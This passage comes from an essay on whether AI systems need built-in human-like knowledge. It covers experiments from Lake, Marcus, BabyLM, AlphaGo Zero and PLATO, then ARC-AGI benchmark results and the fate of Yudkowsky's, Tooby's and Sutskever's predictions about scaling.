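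Money does not explain everything, though. Reinforcement learning was also out of fashion when its revival began with five years of funding from the Air Force and later the National Science Foundation. Most AI researchers then preferred expert systems, which are programs filled with rules taken from specialists. Barto told Communications of the ACM that he and Sutton "had the luxury of being able to be unfashionable". Their method spread when better computers and networks arrived, because it improved with both. Soar had decades of steady work and access to the same computers, but faster chips did not produce its rules.

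## Experiments that build human-like knowledge into machines

Soar and ACT-R depended on people for most of their knowledge. In the 2010s several psychologists proposed a compromise in which neural networks would do the learning but would start with some of what infants seem to know. Researchers can test this proposal by experiment.

### What to build in

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman recommended giving machines "start-up software". It included intuitive physics, such as the expectation that solid objects persist, and intuitive psychology, the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. They also wanted machines to work out causes, build new ideas from familiar parts and use what they learned from old tasks to learn new ones faster. They took no position on whether evolution or early experience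 supplies the start-up software. Either way, a child has it long before she first plays a video game, so it can help her learn the game.

Gary Marcus wanted more of this knowledge to be innate. In an October 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, he listed ten candidates, including objects, causes, sets, paths and cost-benefit analysis. LeCun replied that an AI system needed none of them from the start. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) pointed out that every designer builds something in, even if only a learning rule and a format for storing information. He also admitted that his positive case was weaker than his criticism. As far as he knew, nobody had searched systematically for the kinds of built-in knowledge that help with many problems.

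Marcus (2018) argues in *Deep Learning* that neural networks need too many examples and often learn something shallower than they seem to. He defines a "schmister" as a sister between the ages of 10 and 21. People who read that definition can immediately say whether they have a schmister, but the networks of the time could not learn from a definition at all. He also describes an experiment by the company Vicarious on Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall. A trained network failed when the researchers moved the paddle to a different height. Vicarious's own program, which represented the game as objects with causes and effects, coped with several such changes, but it apparently could not play as wide a range of games.

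### Games without clues

Lake and his co-authors emphasized the example of Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After training on the equivalent of 924 hours of play, DeepMind's neural network scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer scored after about two hours' practice. Two of the co-authors, Ullman and Tenenbaum, watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional after at most 20 minutes of practice.

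A reviewer objected that people come to a new game with years of experience, while the network starts from scratch. Lake and his co-authors agreed, and said that this was their point. But the comparison doesn't show whether a gamer's advantage comes from expectations she had as a baby or from other games she has played. Engineers have since found other ways to make programs learn from less data. In 2021 EfficientZero, a program that learns to predict a game and plans ahead, beat the median human score across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, although its designers had not built in any knowledge of objects or goals.

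*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examined what prior knowledge people use when they play a new game. The researchers designed a game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They didn't tell players the goal. They then made versions that each masked one kind of clue, so that players couldn't use the knowledge that depended on it. A new group of 120 people played each version.

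| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders are plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead (ice cream in place of spikes) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As above for empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
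| Plain blocks, with decoys everywhere | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All clues about objects masked | 20 | 40 |

To check whether the new pictures were just harder to see, the researchers had a learning program play masked versions of a smaller game. The program needed about 4 million actions to solve the original, compared with about 3,000 for people. Masking what the objects were, where they were or what they were for made no significant difference to the program. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, and then needed nearly twice as many actions. Dubey and colleagues think this was because the program used convolution, which builds in a version of the expectation that similar things look alike.

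Players did worst when they couldn't rely on very general expectations, such as that distinct objects are worth exploring. Dubey and colleagues note that infants also acquire general expectations before specific ones. This fits Lake's proposal, but the players were adults, and some of what they knew, such as that keys open doors, is plainly cultural. The experiment shows how much prior knowledge helps people, but not whether a programmer could put the same knowledge into a machine.

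Prior knowledge could also lower people's scores. In another game, the researchers drew a princess and hid extra rewards in what looked like empty space. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game, while a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Letters and made-up words

The best-known attempt to build such knowledge into a machine is a program that Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum published in 2015. It treats a handwritten letter as a series of pen strokes. Given one example of an unfamiliar letter, the program infers which strokes probably produced it. It then looks for another image that the same strokes, drawn slightly differently, could have produced.

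In the main test, the program had to find the matching letter among 20 from the same alphabet. It made errors 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 13.5% for an ordinary convolutional network. It could also draw new examples that judges could barely tell from human ones. All the machines had practised on 30 other alphabets, so experience alone does not explain the difference.

The advantage in recognition lasted about two years. In 2017 Pranav Shyam and colleagues reported an error rate of 1.5% for a neural network with no built-in knowledge of pen strokes. The network compares two images by alternating between them. Their result doesn't cover drawing or splitting a letter into its parts, the abilities that interested Lake most.

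Lake then studied how people combine what they know. Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". In 2017 he and Marco Baroni trained neural networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The networks scored over 99% on new commands that resembled the training examples. But when the training examples included "jump" only by itself, the networks correctly translated only about 1% of longer commands containing "jump".

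By 2023 Lake and Baroni had largely solved this problem using a standard transformer with no special parts. They trained it on a long series of small invented languages, each with different meanings for its words, so it could do well only by learning to combine words. They then tested it and human volunteers on the same new language. For example, if "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. Both got roughly 80% right, and the transformer made some of the same mistakes as people, but it failed on sequences longer than those it had practised on.

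Critics of neural networks were right that ordinary training didn't teach this ability, but a network with no built-in grammar learned it through more training of a suitable kind.

### A preference for simple rules

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) used similar training to give a network a preference that they could state exactly. They started with a Bayesian model, which assigns each hypothesis a probability before any data is taken into account. The hypotheses were formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. For example, AB, ABAB and ABABAB belong to the language "one or more copies of AB". The model gave higher probabilities to languages with shorter definitions.

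To transfer this preference, they drew a language at random from the model, trained a copy of the network on it and measured the copy's errors. They then adjusted the original's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better, and repeated the process for thousands of languages. The finished network had the same design as others of its type but better starting weights.

On 56 new languages, McCoy and Griffiths's network learned from almost as few examples as the Bayesian model, while a standard network needed about ten times as many. It took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, whereas the Bayesian model took up to seven days. This speed let them train it on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children. It then handled some features of English better than a standard network did, including phrases nested inside other phrases.

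Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, doubt that the network acquired the preference at all. They tested it on a language in which every string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 As, it stopped at the right point for strings with up to 38 As and failed on all longer ones. With 100,000 training strings, the limit rose to 45. The Bayesian model had found the rule, so it would be right at any length. McCoy and Griffiths had missed this because their score counted only the 25 most common strings. Longer training also made the network worse at strings it had not seen.

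The tenfold saving still holds for common strings, because the test was the same for both networks. But the method seems to have given the network a good starting point rather than a rule, and a hundred times more data barely improved its counting.

### A child's ration of words

A five-year-old has heard roughly 50 million words. Developers now train large language models on trillions, and 10 trillion tokens is a reasonable round figure. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Compared with 100 million words, a generous allowance for a child, the difference is:

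10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 100,000

At a child's rate of about 10 million words a year, it would take most of a million years to hear that much.

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train the best language model they can on about as many words as a child encounters. One track allows 10 million words and another 100 million. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the current rules, which let a model go through the text ten times and set no limit on computation. A model in the 100-million-word track can therefore train on a billion words in total, counting repeats.

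The main test gives a model pairs of sentences, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. Guessing would score 50%. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed the first three rounds in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. The best model scored 81% when trained on 10 million words and 86% when trained on 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and their majority vote scores 96%.

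These scores are impressive for so little text, but the models do much worse on the constructions that linguists use to argue for innate grammar. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a child has to move the second "is" to the front, although moving the first would be a simpler rule. Models trained on up to 50 million words barely beat chance on such questions, and more text within that range doesn't help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM has not refuted the argument for innate grammar, but that it has not proved grammar must be innate either, since a better general learner might still succeed.

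The challenge has also tested whether imitating a child's experience helps, and mostly it doesn't. Models trained on 4.3 million words of children's conversations scored the same on the main test as models trained on as much Wikipedia text. Several teams put simple sentences first, as parents tend to, but this didn't consistently help. Better engineering did. The best model is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. The second task differs from listening, because a listener can't use words that nobody has said yet. The 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track changes which words it blanks out as it learns, and its training text contained no speech addressed to children.

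The organisers have tried to make the challenge more like the way children learn language. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the text in the first round was the kind of language a child might encounter. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the tests for 2026, which include whether a model learns words in the same order as children and whether the same words are difficult for it and for human readers. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the organisers' announcement of the 2026 round, adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Other researchers held a separate contest for Chinese, described in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026).

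The factor of 100,000 doesn't measure how much innate knowledge machines lack, because large models use their text to learn chemistry, law and programming as well as grammar, and children also learn from what they see, touch and do. Grammar alone seems to need far less text, since the best score rose by only five points when the training text grew from 10 million words to 100 million.

### Go without human games

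DeepMind's work on Go gives the clearest evidence about whether human knowledge affects how good a system eventually becomes. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned from about 30 million positions in human games. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and after three days of training it beat that earlier version 100 games to none.

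The earlier program also used a different network, so this match was not a fair test of training on human games. In a fairer test, DeepMind trained a network of the new design on human games. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network and played better at first, but the self-taught network overtook it within about a day and ended up stronger.

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate. Marcus objected that its designers had built in the rules, convolution, a way to exploit the symmetry of the board and, above all, tree search, which works through possible sequences of moves and keeps count of how each turns out. He also pointed out that DeepMind's earlier Atari system had convolution but none of the rest, and guessed that it would have failed at Go. He saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence for "building in the right stuff to begin with".

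Later programs removed some of this structure. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero matched its predecessor at Go and chess without receiving the rules in advance, and also learned Atari games, but it kept the tree search. In 2024 another DeepMind team trained a transformer to play fast chess at grandmaster level without searching during play. However, it learned from positions that a conventional chess program had scored using search.

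Marcus was right that AlphaGo Zero had a great deal built in, but little of it resembles the human mind. Marcus himself doubts that people are born with this kind of tree search. AlphaGo Zero is evidence for building in structure that suits the task, an approach Michael Nielsen had also defended, but it offers little evidence that engineers should get that structure from psychologists.

### Solid objects

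Physics offers a closer test of core knowledge. Infants look longer at events that seem impossible, and DeepMind researchers proposed a similar test for machines in *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* (2018). Instead of measuring looking time, they compared a machine's prediction errors on films of possible and impossible events. If the errors are consistently larger for the impossible films, the machine has learned something about what normally happens.

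Luis Piloto and colleagues used this method in 2022 to test a model called PLATO. One part of the model represents each object in a scene as a separate set of numbers, and another predicts how each object will move, taking the others into account. After training on films of balls and blocks, PLATO predicted impossible events worse than possible ones for all five principles in the test, including solidity and persistence. Models that represented the whole scene as a single set of numbers did little better than chance. PLATO could learn this from as little as 28 hours of film.

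The comparison is a good one because the models differ mainly in whether they divide the world into objects. But the researchers also gave PLATO the outline of every object and matched each object from one frame to the next. An infant has to work these out, which may be the harder part.

With more data, networks seem to learn at least some of this without built-in objects. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested V-JEPA, a network with no built-in objects that learns from ordinary videos by predicting missing parts in an abstract form. On one standard set of possible and impossible films, it picked the possible one 98% of the time, but it scored only between 60% and 70% on two others. A smaller version beat chance after training on about a week of video. The films differ too much for an exact comparison with PLATO's 28 hours, but together the two studies suggest that a network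 can learn to expect solid objects if it trains on more video.

### Unfamiliar games

Researchers have recently returned to video games because they can invent new ones that no machine has seen. *AXIOM* (2025) presents a program from the company VERSES with built-in assumptions that the screen contains objects, that each moves in simple ways, and that they only occasionally affect one another. On ten games, it beat well-known learning programs after 10,000 steps of play. But VERSES also designed the games, using single-coloured objects that move smoothly and seldom interact, so a program with these assumptions should do well on them.

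Two studies of another family of games, in which people have to discover the rules by playing, come closest to showing how built-in knowledge fares as competing methods improve. In *Language and Experience* (2025), a program that builds an explicit model of each game solved all ten games within ten lives, while the typical person solved nine. A network trained by trial and error solved no levels. Programs that relied on a language model alone solved at most one level per game.

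Eight months later, the language models had caught up. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared people, a network that learns by trial and error, a program with hand-coded knowledge of game mechanics, and eight language models that write out their reasoning before acting.

| Player | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| People | 75% |
| Best language model | 65% |
| Program with hand-coded game knowledge | 64% |
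| Trial-and-error network | 28% |
| Smallest language model | 11% |

The 1-point difference between the best language model and the hand-coded program is not meaningful, because the players did not all attempt the same number of levels. The hand-coded program also had a big advantage, because it considered every rule the designers' game language could express and planned with a simulator of that language. The language models received a list of the objects' colours and positions and some general hints about such games, and had to work out the rest.

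Within one family of language models, the share of levels solved rose from 11% for the smallest model to 55% for the largest. The hand-coded program was still better than the language models at using what it had learned. After first winning a level, it typically needed 34 steps to win again, close to the 32 that people needed. The language models needed between 45 and 88, partly because some repeated their first winning route, including its detours.

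The language models were trained on an enormous amount of text by people who know about keys, walls and monsters. So the study shows that a machine can get much of this knowledge from data, without a programmer writing it in, but not that a machine can do without it.

### Less data or a higher ceiling

Built-in knowledge clearly reduces the data a system needs when it suits the task, as the pen strokes, the preference for simple rules and PLATO's objects all did. There is much less evidence that it raises the best performance a system can reach.

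A hypothetical example shows why these differ. Suppose a general learner has a 20% error rate after 1,000 examples, and that rate halves with every tenfold increase in data. Another learner has built-in knowledge that lets it reach the same error rate with a tenth as many examples.

| Examples | General learner | With built-in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 2.5% |
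| 1,000,000 | 2.5% | 1.25% |

The learner with built-in knowledge always needs a tenth of the data to reach the same error rate as the general learner. But the gap between their error rates shrinks from 10 percentage points to just over 1 as the data grows, and anyone who can get ten times the data can close it. If the built-in knowledge is also slightly wrong, so that the learner that has it can never get its error rate below 3%, the general learner overtakes it before a million examples. Something like this happened in Go, where human games helped the network at first and held it back later.

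None of these studies compares the same system with and without a piece of human-like knowledge up to the scale of today's largest models. The results on letters, physics and unfamiliar games all suggest that the advantage of built-in knowledge fades with more data, but in each case the later network also differed in other ways from the system it was compared with. Built-in knowledge should matter most where more data are hard to get. For example, a robot can't learn from a million falls downstairs, and doctors can't supply a million cases of a rare disease.

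### Where evolutionary psychology comes in

These experiments mostly test ideas from developmental psychology, and none tests evolutionary psychology in particular. PLATO's designers needed to know that infants expect objects to be solid, but not whether or why natural selection favoured that expectation.

Marcus discusses a list by the psychologist Steven Pinker that includes fear, contamination, kinship, justice and mating. He presumes that an AI has no use for the parts about choosing a mate, and he reports no attempt to build in the others. *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*, which Marcus wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis for Communications of the ACM, also cites evolutionary psychology as support for the view that the mind has many parts. Their engineering example is that a self-driving car Nvidia ran with one large network usually needed human help within a few hours,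 while Waymo's cars, which had separate modules, could go for thousands of hours. But those modules handled perception, prediction and decisions, which is how an engineer would divide the task and has nothing to do with human evolution.

A real test would start with a claim that only evolutionary psychologists make. For example, a team could build two programs that trade favours with strangers, giving one the cheat detector that Cosmides and Tooby describe and the other an equal amount of general-purpose machinery. If the program with the cheat detector learned whom to trust from fewer exchanges, and kept its lead as both gained experience, AI researchers would have a practical reason to study Cosmides and Tooby's work.

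## How far large models got without a model of the human mind

While researchers compared small systems with and without built-in knowledge, AI companies ran a much larger and less controlled test. They trained ever bigger neural networks with almost no built-in knowledge of how people think. Yudkowsky and Tooby had both predicted in print that this approach would fall short.

### Two predictions and their opposite

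In his 2002 chapter, Yudkowsky granted that neural networks were "generically intelligent", meaning that a programmer could train them on all sorts of problems. He denied that this made them generally intelligent, and expected such methods to serve at most as tools in the early stages of a larger system. He thought a network could learn any problem with "a sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power". That is, small adjustments must keep bringing small improvements, and the computer must be fast enough to follow them to a good solution.

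In 2015, Tooby denied that there could be a master algorithm. He also predicted that intelligence would not "just appear" once there were enough transistors or networked servers. The first claim is about methods and the second is about hardware, so one can be wrong even if the other is right.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern predicted the opposite in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, arguing that neural networks would keep gaining new abilities as their makers added data and computation. In May 2020 OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a language model more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network. Many people had expected the benefits of size to run out by then, and Gwern admitted to being surprised that they had not.

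Companies now build large models in two main stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict a huge amount of text. It then attempts problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to good scores. Many recent models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Reinforcement learning has distant origins in research on animals, but otherwise none of this depends on a theory of the mind.

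### Coloured grids

The most useful test of these models is the ARC benchmark by François Chollet, who doubted that scaling would be enough. He published the first version in 2019. He designed its puzzles to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, not how much it already knows, so they presuppose only core knowledge and require no language or facts from school.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. Suppose each first grid contains several blue shapes, one with a hole in it, and in each second grid the shape with the hole is red. The solver then gets a new grid and has to produce its partner, cell by cell. Anyone who sees shapes will find the rule quickly, but a program that treats the grid as 400 unrelated cells has an astronomical number of possible rules to search.

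People find these puzzles fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the foundation's yearly competition, says that two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. This is a loose standard, since up to eight of ten people could have failed a puzzle.

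A leading model scored only 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached a verified 92.5%. Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that it also scored over 90% on the first version of the benchmark.

Larger networks alone did not produce this. As of March 2026, models that answered without reasoning first still did poorly even on the 2019 puzzles. Scores rose when models learned to propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another. The extra computation therefore helped partly because engineers had found a new way to use it.

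### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small games in which players have to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. In one game, one action rotates a container and another pours paint. A successful player realises that a small picture in the top left corner is the target, and works out how to line up the container before pouring. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 environments without prior knowledge or instructions.

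The score for each level depends on how many actions the machine takes:

score = (human actions / machine actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions and a machine needs 20, the machine scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. A machine that needs fewer actions than the person scores no more than 100%. At launch, the human action count came from the second-best of ten first-time players.

The foundation also planned to stop a machine once it had taken five times as many actions as a human. Under that limit, any completed level earns at least (1/5)², or 4%. According to figures the foundation revised in April, the best model at launch scored 0.50%, so it must have left most levels unfinished, not just completed them slowly.

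The foundation examined 160 games played by two models that spring, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the results. In the paint game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth step one action that rotated the container and another that poured paint, but it never combined them into a plan. Models also kept mistaking unfamiliar games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 suggested that one game might be Breakout, but the game was about combinations of keys.

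Scores then rose very quickly.

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard test | With the maker's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two columns differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what information it keeps from one move to the next. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The second harness also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses old material when the record gets too long.

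OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for the second arrangement. In the paint game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with its reasoning preserved. The rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold rather than the threefold in the title, so those two figures may not cover the same games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet largely accepted the argument. He ruled out software written to solve the benchmark, but considered general settings fair if every customer could use them.

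The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models with each other, but the second harness seems better for comparing models with people, because a human player remembers her reasoning from one move to the next.

With the second harness, Astra also needed less experience than people did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with about 500 members of the public. Astra took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games. However, the measure doesn't count how much a machine computes between moves, and Astra's 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000.

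In its notes, Astra tracked objects, positions and rules, and invented a compact notation for its plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Its makers had not designed a notation for the games, whereas Soar's designers had needed people to supply symbols like these.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most things people do. The result is also not a clear victory over psychology, because Chollet used developmental psychology to decide what the test should demand, and companies tend to train for the tests they will be judged on. Some knowledge of infants may therefore have influenced Astra through the test, if not through the model's design, though outsiders can't tell how much.

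### How the predictions fared

On a plain reading, Yudkowsky was wrong about neural networks. A transformer is generic in his sense, since a programmer can write one without many complicated parts and train it on words, pictures or game moves. In a 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, he agreed that his intuition about stacking more transformer layers had been mistaken. His defenders reply that he never thought neural networks could not work. They say his main objection, which high scores on puzzles do not address, was that nobody would understand such networks well enough to trust them with great power.

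His condition about computing power partly excuses him. Networks turned out to keep getting a little better at predicting text through small adjustments, and predicting it very well requires some grasp of nearly everything people write about. But if his condition covers this case, his warning had little practical force, because an engineer could meet the condition by buying more computers.

The two harnesses offer Yudkowsky better support. He argued that intelligence needs the right set of cooperating parts, and memory is the kind of part he had in mind. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% when it could keep its earlier reasoning. But OpenAI's engineers provided this memory by preserving and condensing a text record, without having to copy a hippocampus. Their method is much simpler than anything in Yudkowsky's chapter.

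Tooby's prediction about hardware also did badly, though not as badly as the raw scores suggest. More transistors alone would have left machines stuck on Chollet's puzzles. Engineers also had to train models to reason before answering, but they did so without the map of evolved programs that Tooby thought they would need.

The evidence for Tooby's iron law, the supposed trade-off between one ability and another, is mixed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, contradicted it in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that with more pre-training, a model "gets better at everything, more or less uniformly". But GPT-5.5's mistake about Breakout is what Tooby would have expected, because the model's knowledge of one game made it worse at another. If that trade-off were steep, later models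 with still more knowledge should have made more such mistakes, but the scores suggest that they made far fewer.

### A bundle of skills

A defender of Tooby could answer that a large model is a collection of skills rather than one general intelligence, and that its makers trained those skills one by one, roughly as Tooby recommended.

Sutskever's account of the industry gives this answer some support. He has heard that all the companies have teams that produce new reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring. He suspects that researchers often take ideas for these tasks from public tests because they want good results when they release a model. He compares a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He expects the second student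 to have the better career, and thinks today's models are like the first but even more extreme.

In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game when it had software that people had written for the purpose, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Its skill on the familiar game came partly from the people who wrote the software, and it did not transfer to the unfamiliar game.

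The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They argue that nobody can measure this on a single scale without arbitrary choices, such as how much weight to give mathematics relative to grasping a cup. They expect machines to combine superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example. According to OpenAI, it solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, yet it scored 7.8% on puzzle games in the standard harness.

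This supports Tooby's view that intelligence is not one substance. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that a surprising failure does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence. People fail in strange ways too, such as struggling with abstract logic that a simple program handles easily. A model's silliest mistakes and its best results are therefore both weaker evidence about its general intelligence than they seem.

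The defence also changes what Tooby claimed. He expected that engineers would have to build interfaces between the specialised programs. In a large model, one training method adjusts one network for every skill, and nobody writes the interfaces. If the result is a bundle of specialised programs, a general method assembled it. That fits Tooby's description of a finished mind, but it contradicts his claim that looking for a general method was a waste of time.

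In a further experiment, researchers gave Astra a place to write and run its own code while it played. In a game with a maze, guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find its way, then one for combat, and then one to predict the patrols. Tooby would recognise these as specialised programs for separate problems. But a general system wrote each one when it met the problem, rather than getting it from an engineer or from millions of years of selection.

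### What the text carries

Another interpretation of large models' success is more favorable to Tooby and Cosmides. The networks may have relied on evolved knowledge that they acquired from humans.

Text is a product of human minds. Sutskever calls pre-training data "the whole world as projected by people onto text". If people do have a cheat detector, a model could learn much of the same skill from the stories they write, as it may have done with Wason's puzzle.

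On this reading, the critics were right about what a general intelligence has to know but wrong to think that engineers would have to build that knowledge in. Neglecting cognitive science and evolutionary psychology did little harm because models learned the missing knowledge from their training data. The success of large models is therefore little evidence about whether the human mind is a blank slate, since children do not start with a large body of text written by other people.

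The reading is plausible for knowledge about people, but less so for knowledge about the physical world. Writers rarely mention that a cup stays where it is when everyone leaves the room, because readers already know. A network can learn this indirectly from sentences in which someone goes back for the cup. But V-JEPA learned some of the same regularities from video, where objects persist whether or not anybody has an evolved belief that they do. Observing the world may therefore be enough for a model to learn that objects are solid and persistent.

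Nobody has tried the decisive experiment, which would be to train a large language model on text by writers who had not evolved. Text written by other models would not work, because those models learned from human writing.

A model could also acquire what people know without acquiring the mental machinery they use. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, can look for that machinery directly. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported structure resembling a global workspace, a term from a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In his account, many specialised processes run in parallel, and a few results at a time enter a shared space where all the processes can use them. For example, a driver chatting to a passenger barely notices the road until a child runs out, and then the child immediately affects what she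 says, what she remembers and what she does with her foot.

A workspace would solve Tooby's problem of how to make specialised programs share their results. If training produces one without anyone designing it, engineers did not need to borrow it from psychologists, although psychologists were right that it is useful.

However, every transformer has, by design, a shared channel that each layer reads from and adds to, so the presence of one is not a discovery. Baars's workspace is distinctive because it holds little, processes compete to enter it, and flexible behaviour suffers without it while routine behaviour continues. A structure in a network counts as a workspace to the extent that it has those properties. Even then, the likeness might come from imitating human text or from the demands of the task, and the structure alone would not show which.

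### What may still be missing

Sutskever's strongest complaint is that models are much worse than people at applying what they have learned to new cases. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he told Patel. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model is trained on and knows far less, but Sutskever thinks she knows it more deeply and would not make some of the model's mistakes. He describes asking a model to fix a bug in a program. The model introduces a second bug, and when asked to fix that one, it brings back the first.

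Sutskever thinks evolution may explain part of the difference, and he gives emotion as an example. He recalls reading about a man whose brain damage had removed his feelings. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. The case resembles that of a well-known patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. Sutskever suggests that emotions act as part of a value function.

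A value function, the V in Sutton's temporal-difference rule, estimates how well things are going before the outcome is known. A teenager learning to drive, for example, has a sense of how badly she is doing before any examiner tells her. According to Sutskever, developers often train reasoning models without a value function. The model may take thousands of steps towards a solution before it gets a score, which the training method then applies to every step alike. With a good value function, a model that had spent a thousand steps on one approach could learn from the mistake as soon as the approach began to look hopeless.

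Patel objected that such estimates may be hard to learn for programming, because a person often starts with a wrong idea, then goes back and changes it, so a step that looks bad can lead to a good solution. Sutskever replied that learning them might be difficult, but that deep learning could do it.

He made the suggestion about emotions tentatively, saying that evolution "maybe" hardcoded their influence and that pre-training might supply the same thing. He also said that a value function just saves time, because a system can do the same things without one, but more slowly. His evidence is one patient he remembered reading about, and brain damage seldom removes only emotion.

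If Sutskever is right, evolved psychology matters to AI, but hardly in the form Cosmides and Tooby describe. He thinks emotions are fairly simple and mostly inherited from earlier mammals, and that their simplicity makes them useful in many situations. This view is closer to a few general signals guiding a powerful learner than to hundreds of specialised programs.

His argument about mathematics also supports this view. People may see and move so well because evolution has shaped those abilities over hundreds of millions of years, but their distant ancestors did not write software. If people still learn programming from less practice than machines do, he reasons, they may have a better general method of learning. The argument has a gap, since programming could draw on older abilities for language, planning or spatial reasoning. It is still awkward for Tooby, because it uses his own favourite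 evidence, human superiority, to support general learning.

The Decoder updated its report on the interview, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), two days later with a clarification that Sutskever had posted on X. He wrote that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. He has not said what is missing, and he would not describe his own ideas to Patel. He heads a company that has raised $3 billion to pursue those ideas, so he has a financial interest in the view that existing methods lack something.

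Astra's results came ten months later and count against part of what Sutskever said. In small games with fixed rules, a model can now learn from less experience than a typical person needs. But it starts each game with what it learned in training, and ARC-AGI-3 does not measure how much data that training took. The difference that most impressed Sutskever remains, because models still train on trillions of words while a teenager learns from a few years of experience.

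### Psychology as a yardstick

Some of the largest companies now use cognitive science in a way Ringle did not have in mind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, divides general intelligence into ten faculties drawn from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

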